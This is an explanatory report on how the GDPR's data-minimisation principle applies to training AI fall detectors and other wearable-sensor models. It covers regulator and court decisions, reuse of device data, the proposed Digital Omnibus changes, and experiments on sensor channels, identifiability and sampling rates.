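The case of Amazon France Logistique shows how uncertain the outcome can be. The company gives its warehouse workers handheld scanners, which record the items they handle. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) reports that CNIL, the French data protection authority, considered it illegal to measure how long a scanner was inactive. CNIL also considered it excessive to measure how fast workers scanned items or to keep all the data and resulting statistics for every employee. Enforcement Tracker's *AMAZON FRANCE LOGISTIQUE* lists further breaches of the GDPR's rules on informing people and on security.

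In December 2025 the Conseil d'État cut Amazon's fine from €32 million to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court overruled CNIL on three indicators. One of them, which Amazon calls "stow machine gun", flags a worker who scans two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while putting them into storage. Because part of the fine remained, the court evidently upheld some of the other findings.

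The dispute over the indicators was mainly about which features the employer could legally calculate from scan times, rather than the raw readings themselves. A warehouse has to scan its stock, and it is hard to avoid recording the time of each scan. An alert that reacts only to very short intervals between scans reveals less about a worker than a continuous speed score, even though both use the same data. The same reasoning could help a wristband maker that keeps only the moments when acceleration exceeds a threshold.

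Courts have found CNIL both too lenient and too strict. It accepted data in the train ticket case that the CJEU considered unnecessary, and prohibited indicators in the Amazon case that the Conseil d'État considered lawful. A company therefore cannot treat a regulator's opinion as final, which makes it more important for the company to record its own reasons and measurements.

### What authorities advise on training data

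The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, addresses AI training in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). These institutions have their own data protection regulation, but its minimisation rule is worded the same as the GDPR's. The EDPS accepts that models often need large datasets and that a model will make mistakes if its training data does not represent the people who will use it. It also warns that developers tend to collect as much data as they can.

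The most practical advice in the EDPS guidance is to use existing knowledge to assess in advance which types of data are likely to help, and to validate that choice before full training. The EDPS also recommends training on a smaller, representative sample instead of the full dataset. This works well for an institution that already has millions of records. A small pilot study would be better for a company that has yet to recruit volunteers, because sampling from a full dataset would mean recording everyone first.

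Other authorities have also published advice. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton, summarises several of their positions in *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025). The EDPB's main text on the subject is Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. In the table, the EDPS row is based on the EDPS's own guidance, and the other rows are based on CIPL's summary.

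| Authority | On large datasets | What it expects of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EDPS | Often needed for accurate results | Assess the types of data in advance and train on a representative sample |
| EDPB | Acceptable if necessary, including to prevent bias | Compare the volume with less intrusive, equally effective alternatives |
| CNIL | Acceptable, and training may need a lot of data | Estimate the quantity needed, then select and clean the data |
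| ICO (UK) | Not acceptable just because the data might be useful later | State what is adequate, relevant and limited for the particular use |
| Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein | Can be essential to prevent biased results | Limit processing to what a lawful purpose requires |

These authorities set no maximum size, but none accepts size as its own justification. CNIL adds that if several methods would achieve the same result, the developer should prefer the one that needs the least personal data and carries the lowest privacy risk. Under this rule, if a simple model that uses ten features detects falls as well as a neural network that needs the raw signals, the developer should choose the simple model.

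CNIL has also applied the principle to a research dataset. CIPL describes a pharmaceutical company that wanted to study prostate cancer using the medical records of all active patients at the participating centres. Most of these patients did not have the disease, and CNIL refused. Such a study may well need some healthy patients for comparison, just as a fall detector needs recordings of people sitting down or climbing stairs, but that does not justify including every available patient.

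Regulators' advice differs in emphasis. According to CIPL's summary, CNIL limits developers to data that is "useful" for building the system, a weaker condition than "necessary". Since the CJEU has rejected mere usefulness as a justification under a contract, a developer would be unwise to rely on that word. The two German authorities treat the GDPR's accuracy principle as a duty to protect people from flawed systems, which can require more data. The EDPS more carefully distinguishes the legal principle, which requires personal data to be correct, from a model's accuracy, which is the share of its predictions that are right. The two overlap when the model's output is itself personal data. For example, a false record that the wearer fell on Tuesday is both a wrong prediction and inaccurate personal data.

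### Does higher accuracy make data necessary?

The main dispute is over whether data is necessary if it improves a model that would already work without it. Such data can be necessary under the proportionate reading because the system performs better with it, but under the strict reading a gain in accuracy alone does not make more data necessary.

CIPL argues for the proportionate reading, in which minimisation limits unnecessary data but does not require developers to reduce data at the expense of performance. The directive before the GDPR required data to be "not excessive", and CIPL considers the change to "limited to what is necessary" a change in wording only. CNIL's summary of the Cityscoot case still uses "not excessive", which lends this view some support. CIPL also argues that developers often cannot know which data will matter until they have tested a model, so a rigid rule would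 make them discard data that later turns out to be essential. More than 85 companies help fund the think tank, and many of them presumably have an interest in a flexible rule.

CIPL's argument about unpredictability is strongest for the large general-purpose models it mainly discusses. Someone who trains a language model cannot list everything people will use it for. But a company that makes a fall detector knows what the product has to do, can count the falls the detector misses and can run a pilot before recording hundreds of people. If the company is unsure at the start which sensor channels it needs, it has good reason to test several on a few volunteers, but little reason to record all of them from everyone.

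The strict reading relies on the CJEU's repeated statements that exceptions to data protection must stay within what is strictly necessary. It also has a practical advantage, since nearly every sensor channel helps a little and a rule that allowed any helpful data would exclude almost nothing. Asia Biega and Michèle Finck lend it some support in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), arguing that such systems could technically work with much less data than they use. However, their view of adequacy, mentioned earlier, does not fully fit the strict reading.

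The two readings have more in common than the labels suggest. CIPL accepts that data is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same result, and that it must be essential and not merely useful. It also proposes a five-step test:

1. Define the purpose and the measures of success.
2. Consider less intrusive alternatives.
3. Show that the chosen amount of data is necessary and that more would not materially improve performance.
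4. Limit how long the data is kept.
5. Assign responsibility and review the decisions.

A strict reader could accept most of this, but would object to a looser statement elsewhere in the same paper that minimisation permits additional data whenever the benefit outweighs the risks to the people concerned. The CJEU first asks whether a less intrusive means exists, and weighing benefits against risks afterwards does not replace that test. SNCF Connect therefore could not have justified requiring customers' titles by showing that this did them little harm.

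The CJEU's wording in the train ticket case leaves some room for a less strict reading. The court asked whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim "as effectively" by less intrusive means. Suppose a wristband detects 90 of 100 falls using acceleration alone and 93 using pulse as well, with equally few false alarms. Acceleration alone is then less effective, so on a literal reading of the test the pulse data could be necessary. A strict reader would reply that the purpose is to detect falls and that the band already does so without pulse data. A reader on CIPL's side would point to the three people who might otherwise lie on the floor for hours. The CJEU did not have to choose between such answers, because a neutral greeting works just as well as "Monsieur" or "Madame".

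Much then depends on whether the company set a target before it saw the results. If it had decided, for good reasons, that the band must detect at least 90% of falls, the pulse channel is hard to defend. If it had set the target at 93%, acceleration alone fails and the pulse channel may be necessary, subject to the final weighing. This gives the company considerable influence over the answer, so a regulator would want to know where the target came from. A figure based on medical advice or the performance of comparable products would be more convincing than one that matches the result from the largest dataset the company could collect.

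## Reusing data that devices already collect

A company that already sells sensors may not need to recruit volunteers. Suppose a maker has sold wristbands to 100,000 people. Each band sends acceleration and pulse readings to the maker's server, which raises an alarm after a fall and shows wearers their heart rate. The maker wants to train a better fall detector on the stored readings. These readings come from the people who wear the band and include real falls, which volunteers can only imitate.

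Wearers supplied the data for alarms and heart rate displays, and training an AI system is a different use. This new use must be compatible with the original purpose and have a lawful basis. Health data needs a further justification, and a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, restricts taking data from a customer's device. A device maker that satisfies all these rules must still limit the data to what the training needs.

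### Is training compatible with the original purpose?

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company may not use personal data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Unless the person consents to the new use or a specific law allows it, the company has to assess compatibility itself. Article 6(4) lists five factors:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
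- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the company and the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they include health data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes

The first two factors favour reusing the data to improve the fall detector, because wearers bought the band for its alarms and would probably expect the maker to fix missed falls. The inclusion of pulse readings weighs against reuse. If the maker wanted to train a model that estimates life insurance risk, the link to the original purpose would be weak and the consequences possibly serious, so it almost certainly could not use the same readings.

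The CJEU considered a similar reuse in *Digi* (2022). After a server fault, Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customer data into a new database to run tests and correct errors. The court saw a specific link between this work and the customers' contracts because errors could disrupt the service, but it left the final assessment to the national court. It held that Digi breached the GDPR's limit on storage by keeping the copy long after the tests. Correcting a fall detector's mistakes resembles Digi's tests, but developing a new product from the same readings is harder to justify.

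The GDPR treats reuse for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place, including measures to ensure data minimisation. It is unclear how much product development counts as research. Under a draft from June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), private companies can carry out research and use the results commercially, but the research should follow a systematic method and ethical standards and be independent of undue pressure. A published study of how older people fall might qualify, but routine tuning of the alarm probably would not.

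### Consent or legitimate interest

Recital 50 of the GDPR suggests that a compatible use needs no new lawful basis, but a maker would be unwise to rely on this alone, because Article 6(1) requires a lawful basis for all processing. The contract with the customer is a doubtful basis, since the band can raise alarms without anyone training a new model on that customer's data. The remaining options are consent and legitimate interest.

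Consent must be specific and freely given, so agreeing to fall alarms does not mean agreeing to training. The maker should ask separately and keep the alarms working for anyone who refuses. Customers can withdraw consent later, and the maker then has to stop using their readings. Under Article 7(3), the withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful, but a model that still contains personal data may need further treatment.

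Legitimate interest does not require the customer's agreement. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published for consultation in July, set out its three conditions:

1. The company or a third party pursues a legitimate interest.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

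Detecting more falls is clearly a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because a study with a few hundred consenting volunteers might produce an equally good detector. The maker's best reply is that staged falls differ from real ones, which it could check by testing a model trained on staged falls against real alarms. When its interests are weighed against its customers', the maker is in a better position than the companies the EDPB had in mind, which often scrape data without people's knowledge. It can contact its customers, explain the plan and let them opt out before training begins. Customers can also object under Article 21, although the maker may refuse if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override their interests.

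### The extra condition for health data

If the readings count as health data, the maker also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR, which in practice usually means explicit consent. The exception for scientific research requires a basis in EU or national law, so a company cannot rely on it just by calling its project research.

In a 2023 ruling on Meta (Case C-252/21), the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the stricter rule for sensitive data covers the whole set. In a mixed archive, the pulse channel is easy to separate from the acceleration channels, but acceleration readings that reveal an illness are much harder to separate from those that do not, because both come from the same channels. The broad interpretation of health data discussed earlier would therefore extend the need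 for explicit consent to most of the archive.

### Reading data from a customer's device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information from it. It protects the device as well as the data, so it applies even to readings that are not personal. The main exception covers access that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Sending acceleration readings to a server that raises fall alarms should fit this exception, but sending them for training does not. This is consistent with CNIL's view that a car rental company needs consent to collect location data for product improvement.

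In the EDPB's view, Article 5(3) still matters for training on readings that have already reached the server, even though this does not involve reading the device again. Under its 2021 guidelines on connected vehicles, a company that obtained data under Article 5(3), whether through consent or an exception, cannot use the compatibility test to justify another purpose. The company needs new consent or a specific law. Otherwise, it could obtain data for a requested service and then use them for something that would have required consent from the start.

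If the EDPB is right, the compatibility test is of little use to most makers of connected devices. The guidelines are not binding, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR contains no such exception for data from devices. Still, a maker that relies on compatibility and legitimate interest risks having to discard a finished model. Asking for consent is safer, although customers who agree may differ from those who do not, and former customers may be impossible to reach.

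The maker also has to distinguish reuse from new collection. If its bands calculate steps internally and upload only hourly totals, it has no archive of raw acceleration data to reuse. An update that made the bands upload raw signals, or that doubled their sampling rate, would collect new data from every customer.

### What minimisation still requires

Consent or a legitimate interest does not entitle the maker to train on everything it has stored. If 100,000 customers wore their bands continuously for a year, the archive would hold 876 million hours of readings. Most of the readings would show people sitting, sleeping or walking, and the maker would not know exactly what they were doing.

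The maker could instead keep one minute before and one minute after each alarm. With one alarm per customer per month, this would be 40,000 hours, less than 0.005% of the archive. These clips are also more useful, because customers label false alarms by cancelling them. But the clips leave out every fall that the old detector missed. The app could let customers report such falls, and the maker could add the readings from around that time. A sample of ordinary days from a few thousand customers would help the maker check how often the new model raises false alarms.

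The EDPB's web scraping guidelines recommend similar measures for a different kind of data. Before collection, the developer should define precise criteria, filter out certain categories and consider using synthetic data. After collection, the developer can filter again, pseudonymise the data or replace some of it with synthetic data. For the wristband, the first filter could exclude location and pulse before anyone copies the clips into a training set. The maker should also record why it chose two minutes rather than ten.

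Reusing an archive spares people from wearing an extra sensor, but it can expose the data of every customer rather than a few hundred people who agreed to take part in a study. The maker has to compare the intrusiveness of both options before it concludes that the archive is necessary.

### Other makers' data: the European Health Data Space

A company without enough data of its own may eventually be able to use other companies' data through the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data in the EU. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which created the system, entered into force on 26 March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use, such as research, apply only from 26 March 2029.

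Article 51 lists the data that holders must then make available, including data from wellness apps and data that medical devices generate automatically. A wellness app can combine software and hardware, so a wristband that informs its wearer about their health may qualify. The wristband maker, which can apply for data, could therefore also have to supply them. The regulation exempts microenterprises, and member states may add stricter safeguards for wellness-app data. People can opt out of secondary use without giving a reason.

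The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms as part of health research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care or medical devices. Article 54 prohibits uses such as marketing and insurance decisions that disadvantage people. A fall detector for older people has a good chance of qualifying, unlike a model that recommends running shoes.

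Applicants apply to a health data access body, a public authority in a member state, under Article 67. They have to justify much the same choices as under the GDPR:

| What the applicant must explain | For a fall detector |
|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit | Detecting more falls in people over 70 |
| Data, sources and period covered | Acceleration around alarms, from two makers, for one year |
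| Format | Why anonymised data would not be enough |
| Safeguards | Who has access, and how the applicant prevents misuse |
| Duration | How long training and testing will take |

The access body then checks whether the data are necessary, adequate and proportionate for the stated purpose. Under Article 66, it must provide anonymised data unless the applicant has shown that these are insufficient, in which case it can provide pseudonymised data. This procedure is stricter than the GDPR's, under which a company normally makes its own assessment and a regulator may never review it. A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension, but no longer than the purpose requires.

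The company works on the pseudonymised records in a secure processing environment instead of receiving a copy, and it may download only non-personal data. Article 61(3) also prohibits it from trying to identify anyone. The download limit could complicate training, because the company will want to take the finished model with it, and a model that had memorised stretches of a person's signal might not count as non-personal. It would therefore help applicants to plan a test for memorised signal before they train.

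### The proposed GDPR rule on AI

The EU may also change the rules on lawful basis. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. A separate part of the package, on AI, became the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. Under the proposed GDPR changes, a new Article 88c would have let companies rely on legitimate interest for processing "necessary for the interests of the controller" in developing and operating AI, as quoted by the analytics company SealMetrics, unless people's own interests outweighed that interest or another law required consent.

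Article 88c also contained safeguards. Companies would have had to minimise data when they selected sources and when they trained and tested a model. They would also have had to be more transparent and give people an unconditional right to object, which goes further than the existing right in Article 21.

The EDPB and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the proposal in February 2026. Agence Europe (2026) reports that they favoured the rule on legitimate interest if it came with safeguards. They were much more critical of a plan to narrow the definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

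The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, changed its position twice. Its first draft dropped the new definition but kept the AI rule, which the digital rights network EDRi objected to in *The Digital Omnibus*. The second draft, dated 15 April, removed Article 88c. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), much of what remained of the Commission's GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and future EDPB guidance. Recital 33a of the Council's June draft still said that AI development may rely on legitimate interest "where appropriate", but recitals are not binding.

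In September, a leaked draft from the Council's Irish Presidency restored the rule as Article 88bis. ETUCE, a federation of teachers' unions, complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the new version had dropped the Commission's protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. Negotiators then added a reference to the right to object in Article 21, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The member states agreed on their position, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

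### Does a minimisation duty survive?

The specific duty of minimisation in Article 88c appears to be gone. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary of the agreed position, mentions general safeguards and the right to object but no separate duty of minimisation. noyb's *AI* (2026) similarly notes that Article 88bis refers only to existing duties in Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, which would apply anyway.

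The general duty in Article 5(1)(c) would still apply, as it does under every lawful basis. Recital 33a of the June draft stated that the GDPR's other provisions "remain unaffected". Article 24, which the new rule refers to, requires companies to take measures to comply with the whole regulation, including Article 5.

Losing the specific duty could still matter to a person challenging a device maker's use of its archive. The Commission's version named the stages at which developers had to minimise data and made minimisation one of the safeguards attached to the AI rule itself, so the person could have relied on that wording. Under the Council's version, they would have to rely on the general principle, whose meaning for training data is still disputed.

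### Objections and supporters

noyb argues that Article 88bis would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it had something to do with AI. Companies could train on data that people entered decades ago, without asking them, because the law would assume that the companies' interests prevail. According to KIberblick, however, the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). If that is how courts read the text, noyb's description of automatic permission goes too far. EDRi's more cautious objection is harder to dismiss. It warned that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable, and a regulator might then examine a company's reasons less closely.

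Some governments also object. Ströbele Romero reports that Spain wants companies to still have to justify using real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia object to singling out one technology in a law meant to be neutral. In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*).

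Supporters want legal certainty and lower costs. Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the Council's position would reduce compliance costs and boost innovation. SealMetrics argues that developers cannot get consent from everyone whose data they scrape from the web, and that uncertainty about legitimate interest has driven investment out of Europe. The argument about consent is weaker for a wristband maker, which has an account for each customer and can ask for consent in its app. The maker could still benefit from legal certainty, especially if too few older customers respond to the request.

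### What would change for sensor data

For wearables, the Council's position would change less than either side suggests.

| Issue | Current law | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for training | Possible, subject to three conditions | Stated explicitly in the GDPR, with the balancing test |
| Health data the model needs | Usually explicit consent | No new exception |
| Health data left in by accident | No special exception for AI | Allowed under conditions |
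| Reading devices for training | Consent | Consent; none of the new exemptions covers training |
| Data minimisation | Article 5(1)(c) | Article 5(1)(c) |

The new exception for health data covers only data that is present incidentally. The developer must not collect such data deliberately and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the developer must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A maker that trains on pulse readings because they improve its detector could not use this exception.

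Companies would also still generally need consent to read data from devices. The Council wants to add exemptions to Article 5(3), such as for security and a company's own audience statistics. The existing exemption for a requested service would expressly include the service's functions, so a maker might argue that improving the alarm is one of them. That argument seems weak, because the alarm works without adding the customer's data to a training set.

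A new Article 25a could matter more to an outside developer that buys pseudonymised recordings. According to KIberblick, the recordings would not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind them. The developer would then have no GDPR duty to minimise them, but the maker that supplied them would. Removing names might not be enough to prevent identification, because movement and pulse readings can identify people. A company that only processes data on the maker's behalf would still be subject to the GDPR.

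None of this is law yet. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany objected partly because there was no impact assessment, and it had pressed for more far-reaching changes to the GDPR. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and can then begin negotiating with the Council. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. In early October the two were still working through more than 1,500 amendments.

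## Choosing sensors, sampling rates and features

While the EU negotiates over the GDPR, a sensor developer still has to decide which channels to record and how finely. The developer can remove a channel and measure how much worse the model performs and how much harder it becomes to identify the wearer from the remaining data.

### Testing a channel by leaving it out

The developer can run a small pilot in which volunteers wear every candidate sensor, then compare models with and without a channel, as in the earlier pulse example. To measure identifiability, the developer can train two more models to identify the wearer, one using all the channels and the other using the reduced set.

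Suppose removing the pulse channel reduces the number of falls the detector catches from 93 to 92 in 100, and the share of windows that a model traces to the right wearer from 80% to 50%. The channel then barely improves detection but makes wearers much easier to identify. If removing it instead cut detection to 80 in 100 and hardly changed identifiability, the developer would have a good case for keeping it.

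The two comparisons need different test data. To measure accuracy, the developer should split the data by person, because the product has to work for people who were never in the study. To measure identifiability, the training data must include each wearer, so the developer trains the model on some of a person's recordings and tests it on others.

Developers can save computation by testing inputs without retraining the model. *Viveka* (2026), a study of how to save power in smart wearables, shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. One activity depended on both the accelerometer and the gyroscope, while another depended mostly on the accelerometer. The study estimates that leaving out the gyroscope where it adds little could cut the current used for sensing by about 70%, which gives engineers a reason besides data protection to drop channels. However,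 shuffling can overstate a channel's importance because the model has not been retrained to work without it. The method is suitable for a first screening, but the developer should retrain the model before deciding which channels to drop.

Testing channels one at a time can also be misleading. If two channels carry much the same information, removing either one barely reduces the model's accuracy, but removing both may greatly reduce it. The developer therefore has to test combinations of channels.

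### A definition with a tolerance

Shaowang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams*, turned this comparison into a definition. From the full set of features F, the developer picks the subset S with the lowest identifiability, provided that

accuracy with S ≥ (1 − *l*) × accuracy with F

The tolerance *l* is the share of accuracy the developer is willing to give up. If the full model is right 90% of the time and *l* is 0.01, a model using the smaller set must be right at least 89.1% of the time. Ordinary feature selection keeps the features that help the task most, even if they also identify the wearer.

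Neither the definition nor the GDPR gives a value for *l*. The definition also measures the loss from the full set, so a developer who starts with more channels may set a higher accuracy requirement and then need more channels to meet it. A developer who has good reasons for fixing a target in advance, such as detecting 90% of falls, can put that target on the right-hand side instead. This fits the legal test better, because the purpose then determines the accuracy the product needs.

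Shaowang and colleagues explain the definition as a game between a provider and an adversary who wants to identify people. "Provider" here means whoever runs the service, not the role defined in the AI Act. Both players know the training data, including which person each example came from.

1. The provider chooses a set of features and trains a model for the task. If its accuracy is below the agreed minimum, the provider loses outright.
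2. The adversary sees the features and the model, and trains another model to name the person from the same features.
3. The provider's score is the adversary's accuracy with a minus sign, so the provider does best by leaving the adversary little to work with.

The game assumes that the adversary picks from the same family of models as the provider. If the provider uses random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, so does the adversary. This assumption makes the game easier to solve, but a real attacker could use a stronger model.

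### Searching for the best subset

Trying every subset of features is the surest way to find the best one, and it means training two models for each subset. Ten features have 1,024 possible subsets, which a computer can work through. With 135 features there are more than 10^40, and Shaowang and colleagues found that searching the subsets of more than 15 features could take hours on an ordinary server.

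They therefore search in two stages. In the first, they score each feature separately and keep the best 10 to 15. One score that worked well was mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Another divided a feature's contribution to identifying people by its contribution to the task. In the second stage, they try every combination of the remaining features and choose the least identifying one that stays within the tolerance.

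The first stage can discard a feature that is weak alone but useful in combination with others. When Shaowang and colleagues kept only five features after this stage instead of ten, their best accuracy on their body-worn sensor data fell from 82.43% to 77.05%.

### What happened with body-worn sensors

Six of the seven datasets that Shaowang and colleagues used contain network traffic. The seventh, Opportunity, has 135 features from sensors worn by four people. The task was to recognise whether a person was sitting, walking, standing or lying down.

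| | Accuracy on the task | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|
| All 135 features | 87.77% | 99.87% |
| Best subset of the ten preselected features for accuracy | 82.43% | 69.21% |
| Final choice, with a 1% tolerance | 81.68% | 66.46% |
| Guessing among four people | – | 25% |

Identifiability fell by a third, but the adversary still identified the right person two times out of three. The task model's error rate rose from about 12% to 18%. For a fall detector, that loss of accuracy could easily outweigh the privacy gain.

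The paper's summary reports a reduction in identifiability of up to 16.7% with an accuracy loss below 1%. These figures match the results on a dataset of household device traffic rather than those on Opportunity. In the household data, identifiability fell from 69.52% to 52.82% and accuracy from 95.62% to 94.78%. On Opportunity, Shaowang and colleagues measured the 1% tolerance from the best result with the ten preselected features. Measured from the result with all 135 features, as in their own definition, the accuracy loss is about 7%.

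Most of the fall in identifiability also came before the exhaustive search that weighs privacy against accuracy. Cutting 135 features to ten lowered identifiability by 30.66 points, and the search lowered it by another 2.75, for a total of 33.41. One cannot conclude much from four people about how the method would perform on a product with thousands of users.

Shaowang and colleagues designed the method for data that a device sends to a running model, not for training sets. It suits a pilot better than a finished training set, because by the time the set is finished the developer would already have recorded every feature from everyone.

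Dropping a feature does not always mean the device can stop recording a channel. If the model no longer uses the mean acceleration along one axis but still uses its peak frequency, the band has to record that axis exactly as before. Computing the peak frequency on the band reduces the data the server receives, but not the data the sensor measures.

### How to measure identifiability

An identifiability figure means little without the conditions of the test. Recognising one person among four is far easier than among ten thousand, and recordings made on the same afternoon are easier to match than recordings made a month apart.

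*Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (2025) describes an attempt to identify thousands of participants in a US health survey from the way they walked. With 30 minutes of wrist data, the researchers' model identified the right person 97% of the time when they split the data at random into training and test sets, but only 59% of the time when the test data came from a later period. People walk differently when they are tired or in another mood, and the band may sit differently on the wrist. With another method of detecting walking in the recordings, the researchers correctly identified 65% of 15,374 people, whereas a random guess would be right less than 0.01% of the time.

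The later test is closer to the real risk, because an attacker usually has to match recordings from different days. A developer has to use the same test for the full and reduced sets of channels. Because the later test also gives the lower figure, testing the full set on a random split and the reduced set on a later one would overstate how much removing channels lowers the risk.

*Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (2024) found the same pattern in movement data from virtual reality headsets. Identification became harder as the delay grew and easier with more training data per person. Because plain accuracy tends to fall as the group grows, the researchers recommend adding a multiclass AUC, a measure that can be compared across groups of different sizes.

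Measured identifiability also depends on the model used to identify wearers. When Shaowang and colleagues repeated their Opportunity experiment with small neural networks for both the intended task and identification, identifiability at the same tolerance was 49.75% instead of 66.46%. The wearers were no safer, because someone with the same data could still use a random forest. A developer should therefore try several kinds of model and report the highest figure.

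More recordings can also make the adversary stronger. With only a tenth of the training data for both models, identifiability in the Opportunity experiment was 48.73%. A pilot with an hour of data per person may therefore make a channel look less revealing than it will be once the company holds a year of it. But attacks do not always need that much data. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025), a review, concludes that small fragments of wearable data can be enough to re-identify someone after names are removed.

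### What a lower sampling rate costs

A sensor that takes 10 readings a second (10 Hz) can capture movements that repeat up to five times a second. Unless a filter removes faster movements first, they can show up as false slower ones. A rate of 10 Hz is enough to capture the rhythm of walking, at about two steps a second, but it may miss quicker changes within each step, such as the jolt when the heel lands.

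In *Effects of Sampling Frequency on Human Activity Recognition with Machine Learning*, Yamane, Kimura and Morita (2025) used sensors to record acceleration, rotation and the magnetic field at 100 Hz while 30 healthy students performed nine activities. They then discarded readings to simulate lower rates and tested recognition at each rate on people whose data had not been used for training. For the wrist sensor, reducing the rate to 10 Hz removed 90% of the readings without substantially worsening recognition, which improved slightly for most activities.

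Sampling at 1 Hz reduced the F1 score for brushing teeth from 0.876 to 0.605, while the score for walking stayed at about 0.91. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. One reading a second is too slow to capture brushing, because the arm moves back and forth about three to seven times a second.

Other recent experiments found larger losses at 10 Hz. *An Open-Source, Open Data Approach to Activity Classification from Triaxial Accelerometry* (Nikookar, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used a chest patch on 23 people. *EgoCHARM* (2025) tested a motion sensor worn on the head, and *STELLA* (2026) used two public datasets of body movements, MHEALTH and USC-HAD.

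| Experiment | Change in rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yamane and colleagues, wrist, brushing teeth | 100 to 10 Hz | F1 from 0.810 to 0.876 |
| Yamane and colleagues, wrist, brushing teeth | 10 to 1 Hz | F1 from 0.876 to 0.605 |
| Nikookar and colleagues, chest | 50 to 25 Hz | 0.8 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Nikookar and colleagues, chest | 50 to 10 Hz | 3.4 points lower |
| Nikookar and colleagues, chest | 50 to 5 Hz | 8.8 points lower |
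| *Viveka* | 20 to 10 Hz | Accuracy from 84.11% to 80.44% |
| *EgoCHARM*, head | 50 to 15 Hz | F1 from 0.826 to 0.807 |
| *STELLA*, MHEALTH | 50 to 25 Hz | Under 0.35 points lower |

Sampling rates of 50 or 100 Hz look hard to justify for recognising everyday activities unless a test shows a benefit. Whether a rate between 10 and 25 Hz is justified depends on the task, the sensor's position and the model. For falls, Yamane and colleagues cite an analysis of 15 public datasets that found 20 Hz sufficient. The maker of the example wristband, which records acceleration at 32 Hz, would have to explain the higher rate.

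Window length can affect accuracy. In the *STELLA* experiments, each window held a fixed number of readings, so halving the rate on USC-HAD from 100 to 50 Hz doubled the time each window covered, which raised accuracy by 3.37 points. At 12.5 Hz the same approach failed because a window often contained several activities. A developer who lowers the rate should try several window lengths before concluding that the model needs more readings.

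It may also be enough to record only some of the volunteers at a high rate. *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* (2025) compared models trained only on 3 Hz recordings with a model trained on both 3 Hz and 40 Hz recordings from different people. For the people recorded at 3 Hz, the F1 score rose from 66.26% to 80.49% with the mixed model. The results for the 3 Hz models varied widely, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

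### Why a published rate may not transfer

A sampling rate that suits one purpose can be too low for another, even with the same sensor and activity. Straczkiewicz (2026), in *Sampling Frequency Requirements for Estimating Physical Activity Metrics from Wearable Accelerometer Data*, analysed 315 hours of recordings from 321 people to test how well lower rates preserve measures of movement intensity. For walking, with the sensor on the thigh, the error in the main measure was 4% at 20 Hz and 16% at 10 Hz. For running, the error at 20 Hz exceeded the 5% limit used in the study. At 10 Hz, the rhythm of walking was still recognisable, but about 40% of the signal's power was lost.

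Straczkiewicz stresses that these are not thresholds for recognising activities. A band that only detects walking can use a lower sampling rate than one that also reports how vigorously its wearer walks. Following the CJEU's reasoning on night trains, a company that sells both functions should apply the higher rate only to people who use the function that requires it.

The lowest adequate sampling rate also depends on who is tested. Yamane and colleagues studied students aged 19 to 23, and warn that data from older people may need to be sampled at 20 to 50 Hz, because their walking and running can look alike. If the developer of a fall detector picks the lowest rate that works for students, the product may not work for its intended users. The requirement for representative data in Article 10 of the AI Act therefore affects the minimisation test.

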